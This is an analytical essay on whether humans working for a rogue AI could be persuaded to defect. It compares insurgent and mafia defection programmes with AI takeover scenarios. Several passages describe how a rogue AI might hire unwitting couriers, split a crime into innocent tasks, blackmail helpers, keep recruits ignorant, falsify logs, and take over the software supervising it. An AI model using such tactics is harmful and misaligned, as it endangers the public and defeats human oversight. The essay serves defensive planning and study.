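# Whether humans recruited by a rogue AI could be induced to defect

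## AI recruits, defection and the recruit's choice

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own ends against the will of its developers and the law, outside their effective control. In several AI-takeover scenarios, such a system depends on people for things it cannot do itself, especially physical work. A recruit is any human who does work that serves a rogue AI, for whatever reason and knowingly or not. Defenders are the governments, police, companies and other law-bound bodies trying to stop a rogue AI. States have often persuaded members of insurgencies and mafias to surrender, inform or testify. Whether defenders could persuade a rogue AI's recruits to do the same depends a good deal on the type of recruit.

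In February 2026 an account called "Clawdia" advertised for a courier to take a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time. The advert appeared on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, treat the advert as a possible case of an agent ordering a physical act with no human review, though they could not rule out a human operator. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, quotes what looks like the same advert, for a delivery of a cold Pepsi that would take half an hour at most.

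Now suppose the bag holds laboratory supplies and the employer turns out to be a rogue AI. The courier earns perhaps $25, the median price per worker that Mehta and Deshkumar found on the site, and never learns what the supplies were for. If the police later appeal for help, he may not realise that the appeal concerns him. If he does, he has to decide whether to respond, and even then he may not remember anything useful.

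AI agents can already find, instruct and pay people without a human recruiter in between. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), written by a lawyer who signed up as a worker, describes the procedure on RentAHuman: an agent searches profiles by skill, location and price, posts a task, and pays once the work is done. The company's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles and gives collecting a package as a sample job. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. Agents can fill longer jobs too. Fortune (2026) describes how an agent at Andon Labs, a company that lets AI run small businesses, found a barista for a café by posting the listing, screening résumés, interviewing by phone and making the offer.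 None of this is evidence of a rogue AI.

### What recruits know and what holds them

Recruits are witting or unwitting, depending on whether they know they serve a rogue AI. An unwitting recruit cannot knowingly betray it. Recruits also differ in what ties them to the AI, which determines what the defenders' offer would have to outweigh. Combining these two distinctions gives four types that recur in discussions of the problem, though many people fall between them.

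The courier is an unwitting pieceworker, a recruit hired online for single paid tasks with no lasting tie to the employer. On RentAHuman, such workers see the task description but not its purpose. The site's data include a field for the type of employer, but it read "human" for 300 of the 303 adverts that Mehta and Deshkumar collected, including all 99 that came in through software channels rather than the ordinary web page. An AI can also divide a crime so that no single piece looks criminal. Krook imagines an attack on a sporting event for which one person buys fertiliser, another buys a backpack, a third rents storage space and a fourth buys tickets, all of which is legal. English criminal law calls someone whom another person uses in this way an "innocent agent", and Krook expects a hired worker's liability to depend on what the worker knew.

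Witting paid helpers know whom they serve and do it for the money. The closest existing group is probably money mules, people who move funds on behalf of criminals, often through their own bank accounts. *Money Mules*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), sorts them into the unwitting, who believe they are helping an employer or a romantic partner; the witting, who ignore warning signs; and the complicit, who understand their role. (The FBI's "witting" mule has avoided finding out, so he would fall on the border between an unwitting and a witting recruit as defined above.) According to the notice, witting mules generally began as unwitting ones. The same person may go from dupe to accomplice within months, and would be easier to win back before that change.

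Other recruits stay because they are afraid. Krook cites an experiment in which an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair, and a rogue AI with access to private messages would have plenty of material for blackmail. People who joined for other reasons can also face threats later. IC3 warns that criminals may threaten mules and their families with violence if the mules stop.

Other recruits are devoted to the AI because they love it, believe in its cause or trust its promises. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man in England, told a companion chatbot that his purpose was to kill the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence, armed with a crossbow. Krook recounts that the judge found the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason Chail acted. The case is evidence about attachment rather than recruitment, because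 the chatbot had no plan of its own and Chail brought the idea to it.

Political scientists find that pay, fear and belief also keep members in armed groups. Nussio and Ugarriza (2021), in *Why Rebels Stop Fighting*, call these selective incentives, coercion and ideological appeal, and argue that members desert when military or financial decline weakens all three. They limit the argument to centralised, hierarchical organisations and expect it to fit networks and criminal syndicates less well. Scattered pieceworkers who have never met are even less like an army, so every comparison with insurgents needs care.

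### What a recruit can do

The mildest form of defection is to stop working. The AI then loses one worker, which is a small loss where a replacement costs $25.

A recruit can also send a tip, which is a report to the defenders from someone who may know little and need not have changed sides. For example, a courier might photograph an odd parcel and email the police. IC3 advises people who suspect they are money mules to combine stopping with a tip. It tells them to break off contact, stop moving money, keep the receipts and messages, and tell the bank and the police.

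Defection means both leaving the AI's service and helping the defenders, by surrendering, informing or testifying. A recruit who surrenders would ideally also hand over his phone, accounts and message history. One who informs from inside pretends to serve the AI while reporting to the defenders, so he can supply fresh information but risks discovery for as long as he continues. Testimony may be less useful here than against a mafia, because a mafioso who testifies can send his boss to prison, whereas an AI, as Krook notes, has no legal personality and cannot stand trial. Testimony could still convict human accomplices, but information that helps the defenders find the AI's computers, money and other helpers would be more valuable.

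### How defection programmes work

Colombia's defection programme against the FARC, a communist guerrilla army, had all the usual parts. Nussio and Ugarriza's account covers 2002 to 2017. To reach the fighters, the government ran television advertisements and radio broadcasts that carried into remote areas. It offered amnesty (a promise not to punish, or to punish less, those who come forward), a place in a reintegration programme, and money for strategic information. A fighter could accept by handing himself in to any civilian or military authority. Officials then interviewed him to check that he had been a member and to gather information for future operations. The check was a real one, since 3,816 of the 33,592 people in the records never received certification.

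The terms offered to defectors vary between countries. *Maximising Impact of Defection Programming in the Lake Chad Basin* (Berks, Breitung and colleagues, 2025) reports that Niger exempts people who leave the jihadist group Boko Haram voluntarily from prosecution, unless they have committed war crimes or crimes against humanity. They go through a centre that offers psychological support and job training, then return to a community. Nigeria's military-led programme admits only men whom investigators class as low-risk, based partly on what people from their home areas say about them.

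Mafia members more often get the offer after an arrest, as a lighter sentence in return for testimony. Protection from revenge, such as relocation and a new identity for the defector and his family, is a more important part of the offer. A recruit who defects from a rogue AI could fear retaliation by the AI or by people it hires.

Oppenheim, Steele and colleagues (2015) write in *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* that governments and militias reward defectors to gain inside information and to create the impression that the insurgency is falling apart. Seeking inside information would also make sense against a rogue AI, provided its recruits have any to give. Creating an impression of collapse would probably work poorly against an AI whose pieceworkers do not know that they belong to anything.

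A defection programme also needs someone to run it. A US Army primer for military advisers, PKSOI's *Crippling Insurgencies* (2020), stresses that the government of the affected country manages most such programmes, while outsiders advise and supply resources. But a rogue AI may affect more than one country. The adverts that Mehta and Deshkumar studied named places in 46 countries. A hiring platform could pass on a tip from any of them, but it could not promise anyone immunity from prosecution.

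### Four steps to a useful defection

For a recruit's defection to help the defenders, four things must hold:

1. He suspects whom he serves.
2. He can reach the defenders, through a channel he knows of and dares to use.
3. He judges defecting better than staying.
4. He knows something that helps.

Each step is conditional on those before it. Let *p*₁ be the chance that a recruit suspects, *p*₂ the chance that he can reach the defenders given that he suspects, and so on. The chance of a useful defection is then *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄. With an invented figure of one half for every step, the product is one in sixteen, or about 6 percent. Because the chances are multiplied, a programme can do well at three steps and still fail. If almost nobody suspects, there will be few useful defections, however large the reward.

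The conditions also matter because the recruits who get through the first three steps are not a random sample. If a fifth of all recruits know something useful, *p*₄ could still be higher or lower than one fifth. Those who reach the fourth step might be better informed than average, since recruits who have guessed the employer's nature have probably seen more. Or they might be worse informed, if the AI shares its secrets only with the devoted and the frightened, who are the least likely to leave.

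Even if each recruit is unlikely to defect usefully, defection can be a danger to an AI that has many recruits. If fifty recruits each have an independent one-in-sixteen chance of defecting usefully, the chance that at least one does is about 96 percent. The independence assumption is the weak point in this calculation, because if the AI gives all fifty the same convincing cover story, they may all fail at the first step.

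### The recruit's decision

The third step is a choice, and a simple inequality sets out what goes into it. The recruit defects when

*cA* − *rH* > *qW* − *dP*

The left side is what he expects from defecting, and the right side is what he expects from staying. He makes all the estimates himself, and they may be badly wrong.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A* | value to him of the defenders' offer: amnesty, money, protection |
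| *c* | his belief, from 0 to 1, that the defenders will keep it |
| *H* | harm that retaliation would do him |
| *r* | chance of retaliation if he defects |
| *W* | value to him of what the AI offers: pay, promises, a cause |
| *q* | his belief, from 0 to 1, that the AI will deliver it |
| *P* | penalty if the defenders catch him still in the AI's service |
| *d* | chance that they catch him if he stays |

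The rule is a simplification made for this discussion. It puts money, fear and loyalty on one scale and treats a decision that people often reach over months as a single calculation.

Even so, it separates things that are easy to confuse. The offer is multiplied by *c*, so a recruit who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the defenders will keep their word values a million-dollar reward at a hundred thousand dollars. Past conduct affects whether he has reason to believe them. Berks and colleagues report that the first group in Niger's centre could not leave for over two years, although the programme was meant to last no more than one. *A* also has to be net of any punishment the recruit still faces. IC3 warns that mules can face prison, fines or community service even if they were unwitting, and a recruit who has read that warning may think that accepting the offer would leave him worse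 off.

Different terms matter most for different types of recruit. For a paid helper, *W* is mostly wages, and the defenders can try to outbid them. A blackmailed recruit may get nothing from the AI and stay only because of *rH*, so he would respond to an offer of protection but not to money. For a devoted recruit, *W* includes the success of the cause, which no government can match with money, though defenders may be able to lower *q*. Oppenheim and colleagues found a similar pattern among Colombian ex-fighters. Those who had joined out of conviction were less likely to defect overall, but more likely to leave or switch sides when their group strayed from its ideology.

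The rule gives equal weight to the chance of a punishment and to its size, so halving *r* has the same effect as halving *H*. But Nussio and Ugarriza cite extensive criminology research finding that the certainty of punishment deters people better than its severity. If that holds for recruits, the defenders would gain more by making retaliation unlikely than by softening its effects, and more by catching people often than by threatening them with long sentences.

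The rule's other fault is that it compares defecting only with staying, when a recruit can also quit and say nothing. That is the obvious choice for a pieceworker who has just worked out whom he served, because the next $25 hardly tempts him and silence looks safe. If quitting quietly is worth about zero to him, the defenders' offer must also make *cA* exceed *rH*, however little the AI pays.

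## The case that recruits could be turned

Governments have induced tens of thousands of people to leave armed groups that killed deserters. The optimistic case is that if a guerrilla will risk execution to go home, a person whom an AI hired last month should need less persuading. This evidence comes from campaigns against human organisations, and the analogy with an AI holds better in some respects than in others.

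### How many people left

South Vietnam's Chieu Hoi ("Open Arms") programme offered a pardon, job training and help with resettlement to members of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the south. *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971* (Koch, 1973) puts the number of defectors at more than 194,000. In the best year, 1969, 47,023 people defected, including Viet Cong soldiers equal to about a fifth of the force's estimated strength. The programme cost about $350 per defector that year. American field officials thought it gave better value than any other counterinsurgency operation in the country.

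That total is inflated. American advisers believed that only 8,000 to 10,000 of the roughly 16,000 people who had come in by the end of 1964 were genuine defectors. Officials later reclassified some of the 1969 intake as refugees or forced labourers. A man could also be counted twice if the Viet Cong forced him back into service after he had gone home and he defected again. Koch, who had worked on the programme, did not attempt to assess it critically. But the defections did hurt the Viet Cong. In a captured assessment from April 1971, one of their regional headquarters reported that half of the local guerrillas in some districts had joined the enemy.

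Some surrenders were fake. Evidence of Viet Cong infiltrators among the defectors first appeared in 1967, and no overall count was available. When the insurgents called for a general uprising during the Tet Offensive of early 1968, no defector on record went back to the Viet Cong, and many fought to defend the reception centres. Some officials had expected defectors to turn on the government as soon as that call came. A rogue AI could also send someone to surrender and mislead investigators. Investigators could check that person's story against payments and messages, which is more evidence than a guerrilla would bring, though a capable AI might forge some of it.

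Counting defectors also exaggerates the damage when the group can replace them. In Colombia, 19,504 members of the FARC deserted and joined the government's programme between 2002 and 2017, almost as many as the roughly 21,000 armed fighters the group had at the start. *Why Rebels Stop Fighting* attributes this total partly to rapid replacement, since more than a quarter of the deserters had belonged for less than a year. The FARC shrank to fewer than 9,000 fighters by 2008, yet it lasted long enough to negotiate a peace agreement. An AI that could hire couriers cheaply would withstand such losses more easily.

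None of these counts shows how many people would have left without a programme. The best estimate concerns the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a Ugandan rebel group known for abducting children and making them fight. A military offensive in 2008 scattered the LRA across remote parts of three neighbouring countries. The UN and aid organisations then expanded small FM radio stations there, which broadcast appeals to come home.

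Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2018), in *The Reach of Radio*, used differences in terrain to separate the effect of the broadcasts from that of other events. They divided the region into squares about 14 kilometres across and calculated how much of each square could receive the messages in each year from 2008 to 2015, based on each antenna's position, height and power and the terrain around it. They then compared each square with itself over time, as stations opened or grew stronger. Whether a ridge blocks a signal should be unrelated to the morale of the fighters behind it, so if defections rose more where reception improved, the broadcasts were the likely cause. As a check, they placed imaginary stations at random on the map and found that coverage from these had no effect on the conflict.

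*Rebel radio* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published study, gives the final figures. The broadcasts accounted for 297 of the 2,073 people recorded as returning from the LRA, or roughly one in seven, and for about 1,151 fewer deaths. The other returnees would have left without the radio, though perhaps not without the amnesty it advertised. The study's 2018 draft credited the radio with 520 returnees, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

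Italy's record is longer but harder to interpret. A 1991 law raised the penalties for mafia members and offered full or partial amnesty to those whose information led to further prosecutions. *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013) reports that more than a thousand mafiosi have cooperated since. Mafia murders climbed to 719 in 1991, then fell to 119 by 2007. The paper uses murders because nearly all of them are discovered, whereas a low count of other crimes may only mean that the police are missing more of them. Murders rose and fell in the same way in four provinces with separate mafia clans, so the end of a single gang war probably doesn't explain the drop. Robberies and kidnappings increased during the 1990s, so a general fall in crime doesn't explain it either.

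The law was also followed by a rise in prosecutions per reported crime for mafia association, to about two, while the figure for ordinary criminal association stayed near one. One crime reported by the police can lead to several prosecutions if an informer reveals others. However, the provincial data begin only in 1993, so Acconcia and colleagues could not test for a sudden change in 1991. They also acknowledge that extra resources or more aggressive prosecutors might explain part of the trend. Italy's results are consistent with the law having worked, but they are weaker evidence of causation than the radio study.

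### What one defector can give away

Most defectors are not important people. The Viet Cong who defected came mainly from the lower ranks, and only about 12 percent of FARC deserters had held any command. In Italy, bosses such as Totò Riina and Bernardo Provenzano refused to cooperate even though they faced several life sentences. An optimist could reply that a programme can fail with nearly every leader and still justify its cost because of a handful of defectors.

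Tommaso Buscetta is the best example. Before he defected, Italian prosecutors had a dismal record against the Sicilian Mafia. A trial about the heroin trade that opened in 1967 ended with every defendant acquitted. Another in the same period ended with ten convictions among 114 defendants. In a third, begun in 1969, all sixty-four defendants from Corleone went free. Acconcia and colleagues note that much of the evidence in that trial was thin and had been tampered with, and that there were no defectors to testify.

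In the 1980s Buscetta became the first important mafioso in Italy to break the code of silence. He told the judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino about the Commission, a council of leading mafiosi that settled disputes and made the main decisions. His testimony let Falcone argue that if the Mafia was a single hierarchy under the Commission, its leaders were responsible for crimes their subordinates committed on its behalf. This argument became known as the "Buscetta theorem".

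Buscetta's testimony was the basis of the Palermo Maxi Trial, in which 474 defendants faced charges that included 120 murders, drug trafficking and extortion. Most of the crucial evidence came from him and a second defector, Salvatore Contorno. The trial ended in December 1987, after almost two years, with 360 convictions. Nineteen leading bosses and killers received life sentences, and the others received a total of 2,665 years in prison. Buscetta also testified in a large drug trial in New York and later lived in the United States under a new identity.

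Besides his testimony, prosecutors had a charge that their predecessors in the 1960s lacked, because a 1982 law had made it a crime simply to belong to a mafia. They still had to prove that the organisation existed and who was in it, which is hard without an insider.

Since an AI cannot stand trial, the military cases may be a closer match. In April 1968 a defector named Tran Van Dac revealed Viet Cong plans for a second wave of attacks, which failed in early May. Ogden Williams, an American who had directed support for the Chieu Hoi programme, said that this information alone more than justified that year's investment in it. He had good reason to praise the programme, but even if he exaggerated, his claim implies that one defector was worth more than thousands of others. In Colombia, deserters supplied some of the information behind the 2010 bombing that killed Mono Jojoy, one of the FARC's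 most admired commanders.

The equivalent for an AI would be someone who rents its servers, moves its money or passes its instructions to other people. An AI has to run on physical computers, and whoever installed them could lead the defenders to the building. Buscetta's evidence took years to produce convictions, but an address could be useful the same day if the AI had not already copied itself elsewhere.

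A courier would rarely know anything like that, but low-ranking defectors can help the defenders find the people who do. Acconcia and colleagues point out that bosses keep away from the crimes themselves, so it often takes a subordinate to link them to those crimes. Their sparse data for 1995 to 2005 show more arrests of bosses where more members had entered the programme.

### Why members left

Few Viet Cong defectors left because they had changed their minds about politics. *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale* (Carrier and Thomson, 1966) drew on interviews with former Viet Cong and on personnel cards for more than a thousand. Koch reports that the study found mostly personal reasons: bad food, illness, constant moving, tight supervision, fear of dying without a decent burial, and homesickness. Many defectors still approved of some of the Viet Cong's aims, and many expected it to win.

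Colombian officials recorded a similar mix of reasons. Abuse within the group was the main reason for 32 percent of FARC deserters, and another 32 percent mainly wanted to change their lives. Military pressure accounted for 8 percent and missing one's family for 7 percent. Only 4 percent named disagreement with the group, though 10 percent of those who had held some command did. The officials fitted the answers into fixed categories, so the percentages are rough.

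Mafia members had a more specific worry, prison, and rarely cooperated before they were under investigation. Acconcia and colleagues compared judicial districts between 2000 and 2007 and found that fewer mafiosi came forward where and when courts acquitted more defendants. The relationship was statistically significant only in the ten districts with the strongest mafias, but it makes sense, because a defendant who expects to be acquitted has little to gain from a deal. Hostility between rival clans probably helped too, and the economists suggest that prosecutors may have pushed for the 1991 law when this hostility had left many members ready to defect.

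Discontented people also need to know there is a way out. The broadcasts to LRA fighters explained where to surrender and let former fighters describe their freedom and good health. Parents spoke to sons and daughters whom the rebels had abducted. UCU Standard, a Ugandan university newspaper, quotes one former rebel who decided to leave on the day he heard his mother say on the radio that she had forgiven him. Researchers writing for Good Authority, a political science website, found that messages worked best when they addressed particular commanders and included recordings or photographs from relatives and recent defectors.

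Armand and colleagues surveyed former members of the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) in northern Congo. About 96 percent had come across messages encouraging defection, on the radio or through other members, and 67 percent said the broadcasts had influenced their decision to return. The survey didn't include members who heard the messages and stayed, so the 67 percent figure doesn't measure how often the broadcasts succeeded. The survey does show that news of a way out spread within the group, since 94 percent had heard other members discussing the broadcasts even though the LRA punished disloyalty with death.

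Prospects outside the group also mattered. The broadcasts had more effect when the world price of cotton rose and less when the price of groundnut oil rose. The economists could not establish exactly why, but they raise the possibility that a higher price for a crop grown on small farms makes civilian work more attractive, while a higher price for something easy to seize makes looting more attractive.

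Several of these motives would be missing in an AI's recruits. A courier who works from his own flat is not hungry or in danger of an air strike, and he can see his family whenever he likes. Defenders could not rely on hardship to prompt defections, but they could still use fear of prison and publicize the way out. If the AI hired through a website, the company that runs it would presumably know who had taken the jobs and could write to each of them, instead of broadcasting across whole forests as the radio stations in central Africa had to.

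### Why an AI might command less loyalty

The optimistic case therefore depends mainly on an AI's recruits having few ties that would keep them from defecting. The strongest evidence that such ties matter comes from the 'Ndrangheta, a Calabrian mafia that recruits through blood relationships. At the end of 2008, only 95 of the 833 participants in Italy's protection programme were former 'Ndrangheta members, while the Sicilian Mafia and the Camorra, the mafia around Naples, each accounted for about a third. These figures aren't adjusted for the groups' different sizes. Still, the obvious explanation, and the one Acconcia and colleagues favour, is that an 'Ndrangheta member who talks has to send his own relatives to prison.

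The AI's recruits have no such relatives in the business, and most would have no comrades in it either. The Viet Cong organised its soldiers in cells of three, who lived and fought together, encouraged one another and watched one another for low morale. The FARC gave its members regular political lessons and built up an archive of more than 500 songs about its origins and ideals. A man who left either group abandoned people who had kept him alive. Two recruits paid by the task to carry halves of the same parcel have probably never met, so neither would feel that he was betraying the other by calling the police.

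Such ties affect how much a recruit must be offered to defect. In a model by Acconcia and colleagues, a boss hires a subordinate who, if the police catch him, chooses between silence and a deal. The more cohesive the organisation, the more generous the amnesty has to be, and it may have to include a cash reward. By the same logic, a modest offer might be enough for people who feel no attachment to their employer. But an amnesty also lowers the punishment that a new recruit expects, so the boss can hire him for less. If everyone knew that an AI's helpers would go free by confessing afterwards, some people might be more willing to take its money. Acconcia and colleagues conclude that the best-designed amnesty still reduces crime overall.

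Recruits who never chose to join should be especially easy to win back. In one set of interviews that Koch reproduces, Viet Cong defectors who had been forced to join had served for a median of 7.5 months before leaving, compared with 36 months for volunteers. The sample was small, at 39 coerced recruits and 85 volunteers, and included only people who eventually left. But the difference fits the idea that forcing people to serve doesn't make them loyal. An AI that relied on blackmail would have the same weakness as long as its victims thought someone could protect them.

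Paid recruits are a more mixed case. Oppenheim and colleagues found that Colombian fighters who had joined for economic reasons were less likely to leave if their group had indoctrinated them politically, and less likely to defect if they had opportunities to loot. An AI that hires strangers for single tasks offers neither. One that lets its helpers enrich themselves, or spends months talking them into a cause, could retain them much better. The argument that recruits have little loyalty is therefore strong for people hired by the task but weak for anyone who has grown attached to the AI, as Chail did to his chatbot.

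The recruits of a rogue AI also have a reason to defect that mafiosi lack. A mafioso can expect to prosper if the Mafia does. If an AI takes over and has no further use for people, its recruits will suffer along with everyone else. Let *L* be what a recruit would lose if the AI won, including the lives of his family, and let *x* be the chance that his own defection would prevent it. He then defects when

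*cA* + *xL* − *rH* > *qW* − *dP*

The new term, *xL*, can be huge or negligible. Someone who knows where the AI's computers are might put *x* at one in ten, and then hardly any payment could compensate him for staying silent. For the courier, *x* is close to zero, however much he values his family. Everyone would benefit from the AI's defeat, so each recruit is tempted to leave the risk to somebody else. *Why Rebels Stop Fighting* describes the same problem among rebels, who would all benefit from a revolution whether or not they had fought for it. The motive to defect that *xL* adds is strongest in the people whose information is worth most, which helps the defenders.

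But how large *L* seems to the recruit depends on what he believes. Someone who thinks that the AI will reward its friends, or that its victory would be good for humanity, would see *L* as small or even negative. Defenders would have to persuade him otherwise while an AI that talks to him every day argued the opposite.

### Programmes against groups that are losing

A sceptic can answer that defection programmes mostly take in people from groups that are already failing, and there is good evidence for this. In areas where the FARC had traditionally been active, desertions roughly doubled in the three months after the army killed a senior leader or carried out a major hostage rescue. They also rose when the FARC's income from coca fell. Chieu Hoi's intake rose and fell with the government's fortunes. It dropped from 1,700 a month in May 1963 to fewer than 100 in November, when a coup overthrew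 President Ngo Dinh Diem. It fell again in 1968, the year of the Tet Offensive, and peaked in 1969, after the offensive had failed and the government had regained much of the countryside.

The radio study partly answers this objection. It compared places within the same years and the same weakening rebel group, the LRA, and found that more fighters came home where the broadcasts reached. The messages therefore had some effect beyond that of the group's general decline. The study does not show how they would have worked on a group that was gaining ground.

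Defenders can also help cause the decline. A rogue AI might well start with little money and few helpers, and if banks froze its accounts, its paid recruits would notice within days.

If the AI were visibly winning, its recruits would have reasons both to defect and to stay. An insurgent who sees victory coming wants to be on the winning side, but a recruit who expects the AI's victory to be a disaster for him too has more to fear as it gets closer. He may also conclude that nothing he does will stop it. The best time to win him over is probably while the AI is dangerous enough to frighten him but still weak enough to beat.

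That window might be short, so the defenders would need their programme in place beforehand. In South Vietnam, for example, some 4,000 Viet Cong surrendered in a single province in the last week of November 1964, in response to a campaign run by higher authorities. Nobody had told the provincial officials about the campaign, and they had no food, housing or medical care ready. Most of the defectors left within a week.

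## The case that most recruits could not be turned

In the most detailed AI takeover scenarios, the AI usually has human helpers, but hardly any of them betray it. This may be an oversight, but it also follows from who the helpers are. They don't know whom they serve, the AI can easily replace or watch them, or it needs their help for only a few months. If most recruits would be like this, the record of guerrillas and mafiosi who changed sides is a poor guide to whether they would defect.

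### Human helpers in the takeover scenarios

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a June 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines a huge population of AIs, each about as capable as a person, that cooperate to overthrow humanity. People can switch off the servers the AIs run on, so the AIs need an "AI headquarters", a site they control where they can run more copies of themselves and build robots or weapons. Human allies could buy or rent the site. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs might win allies through manipulation, deception, threats, or genuine promises to treat them better once the AIs are in charge. The AIs would also give their allies inventions and instructions for making money. To the authorities, this might look like a few people renting servers for financial trading.

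A defection programme would especially want to reach an ally who leases a site for the AIs, since he knows the address. Karnofsky doesn't consider that the ally might reveal it, but some of the arrangements in his essay would limit the damage. The AIs could spread across several sites, or hide on the servers of companies that believed the AIs were working for them. They might not even need an ally to lease a site, because an AI can pose as a customer and rent server time online.

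Other helpers work for pay. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that an AI that had escaped human control could act in the physical world by stealing cryptocurrency, as North Korea does, and using the money to hire people, including criminals, "under false appearances". The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that somebody has to open the bank account in person. Shulman replied that stolen money would not be enough to build a national army, but it would make a range of covert, illegal actions possible.

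In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a longer story about an AI called Sable, which steals its own files from the company that built it. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable befriends isolated people, runs social media accounts through human proxies, bribes researchers, supplies criminal organisations with better tools, and has an intermediary place advanced robots in a remote barn. It also manages without helpers where it can, for example by earning wages as a remote freelancer, using AI-generated video for the job interviews.

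The most powerful helpers are governments. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a rogue AI called Agent-4 leaks its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that any country with enough computers can run it. It then writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, offering to help them keep up with the United States and tempting some with personal political gain. Meanwhile, it helps hackers and crime syndicates, because governments with a crime problem will be more willing to let Agent-4 solve it. It also works with a few terrorist groups to make viruses.

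### Does anyone in them change sides?

AI Futures Project comes closest to imagining a defection programme. In its scenario, the United States threatens to expel the diplomats of any government that harbours Agent-4 and restrict trade with it. It also sets aside 15 percent of the country's AI computing power for governments that let American inspectors look for Agent-4 in their large data centres, and gives its closest allies votes on some of the biggest decisions about AI. Those allies accept quickly. More than a dozen other countries, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse and start using Agent-4. The offer doesn't guarantee them access to later, more capable models, and they think it would leave them dependent on the United States. Most governments receive the offer before they rely on Agent-4, and nobody tries to win over the terrorists, so the United States is competing for recruits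 more than turning them.

In Sable's story, one helper talks to the police but can't lead anyone to Sable, because he doesn't realise that he was serving it. He is a researcher, arrested after a virus escapes from an institute in San Francisco. He claims that he was trying to make a beneficial virus at his AI's suggestion, but the logs show the AI repeatedly warning him against it. SuperSummary mentions that Sable falsifies other logs to hide its actions, so a reader may suspect that the researcher is telling the truth.

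As for Shulman, he discusses rebellion against an AI that already rules, but not a hired helper who goes to the police.

None of this shows that real recruits would stay loyal, because a scenario shows how something could happen, not how likely it is. TakeoverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, which cites Karnofsky's essay, presents its story as one of many possible takeovers, not as a prediction. For its later scenario, AI Futures Project assumed from the outset that AI's powers of persuasion and manipulation would play a larger role than in *AI 2027*. That the fictional governments in the later scenario are willing to host Agent-4 is therefore partly an assumption rather than a finding.

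Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that the details don't matter. *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the plot as one arbitrary route among many to the same end, and rests the case on the arguments in the first part of the book. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the same site, explains that they wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have. On this view, if one helper went to the police, the AI would try something else. They compare facing a superintelligence to playing Stockfish, a chess program so much stronger than any human that anyone can predict it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves.

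The comparison to a chess program, which starts with all its pieces on the board, works less well early on, while the AI is weak. Sable has only 2,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, when it begins operating independently, and someone who led the police to them in the first week could seriously harm it.

### Ignorant and easy to replace

Krook compares a criminal AI to the mastermind in a heist film, who assembles a team of specialists, gives them instructions on a need-to-know basis, and is sometimes the only one who knows the whole plan. A human boss can manage this with a small crew, but with a large one he needs deputies, who then know a good deal. An AI could instead run many copies of itself and brief a thousand strangers separately on the same day. This would remove the middle ranks, which in a human organisation include many of the people who know names, routes and accounts. The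 strangers would also be as cheap to replace as any courier on RentAHuman.

But Krook also notes that in heist films the original plan almost always fails and the mastermind has to come up with another. People who don't know the plan are bad at improvising. A courier who finds the door locked will probably go home unless the AI tells him what to do, and every extra instruction gives him more to tell the police.

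### Few helpers, and not for long

A recruit who informs on an AI endangers it most while it depends on secrecy. Shulman told Patel he would expect a takeover to begin in secret if possible, because the chips a large AI needs are fairly easy to identify and are vulnerable at first. An informer could do the AI less harm once it had an army of robots. The risk from informers therefore depends on how many people could give the AI away during the secret phase and how long that phase lasts.

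Suppose that each of *n* recruits has the same chance *h* of giving the AI away in any month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so within *T* months is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿᵀ

If each recruit has a 1 percent chance of betraying the AI each month (*h*), an AI with five recruits has about a 10 percent risk of betrayal during a two-month secret phase. With fifty recruits, the risk is about 63 percent over two months, and betrayal is practically certain over two years. The 1 percent is invented, and the real rate would vary over time. For example, a public appeal or a mass death could raise it for all the recruits at once.

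Sable's secret phase is short. It spends about two months gathering money and helpers, and three months later its main concern is sabotaging rival AIs. The Viet Cong defectors in Koch's account who had been forced to join took a median of 7.5 months to leave, so over half of even these reluctant recruits would still have been at work after five months.

An AI could also reduce *n*. Shulman argues that it would need fewer allies if it made each one stronger. He cites the initial invasions in the two Iraq wars, when better-aimed weapons helped American forces inflict roughly 100 casualties for each one they suffered.

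However, an AI can't easily keep its helpers both few and ignorant. In the attack on a sporting event that Krook imagines, four people each make one innocent purchase. One person who made all four would be much more likely to work out what they were for. Using fewer recruits would therefore tend to make each one more likely to give the AI away and able to reveal more about it.

Some plans avoid this trade-off because the AI recruits nobody. In one that Shulman describes, AIs secretly take over the software that is supposed to supervise them. Companies and governments go on building data centres, robots and automated weapons, and the reports they receive show no problems until the machines stop taking orders. By then, thousands of people have helped the AIs just by doing their ordinary jobs. An engineer might notice something odd and raise the alarm, but an amnesty wouldn't make him more likely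 to notice it.

That plan is also hard for the AIs because, while people still train them, training reinforces whatever people rate highly, and people would rate evidence of a conspiracy very highly. Shulman therefore called the plotters' situation "astonishingly difficult", harder than what any human coup plotters face. His argument is about AIs informing on each other, so it gives little reason to expect human helpers to defect. It does suggest that some plots would fail before the AI had recruited anyone.

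### Power without human cooperation

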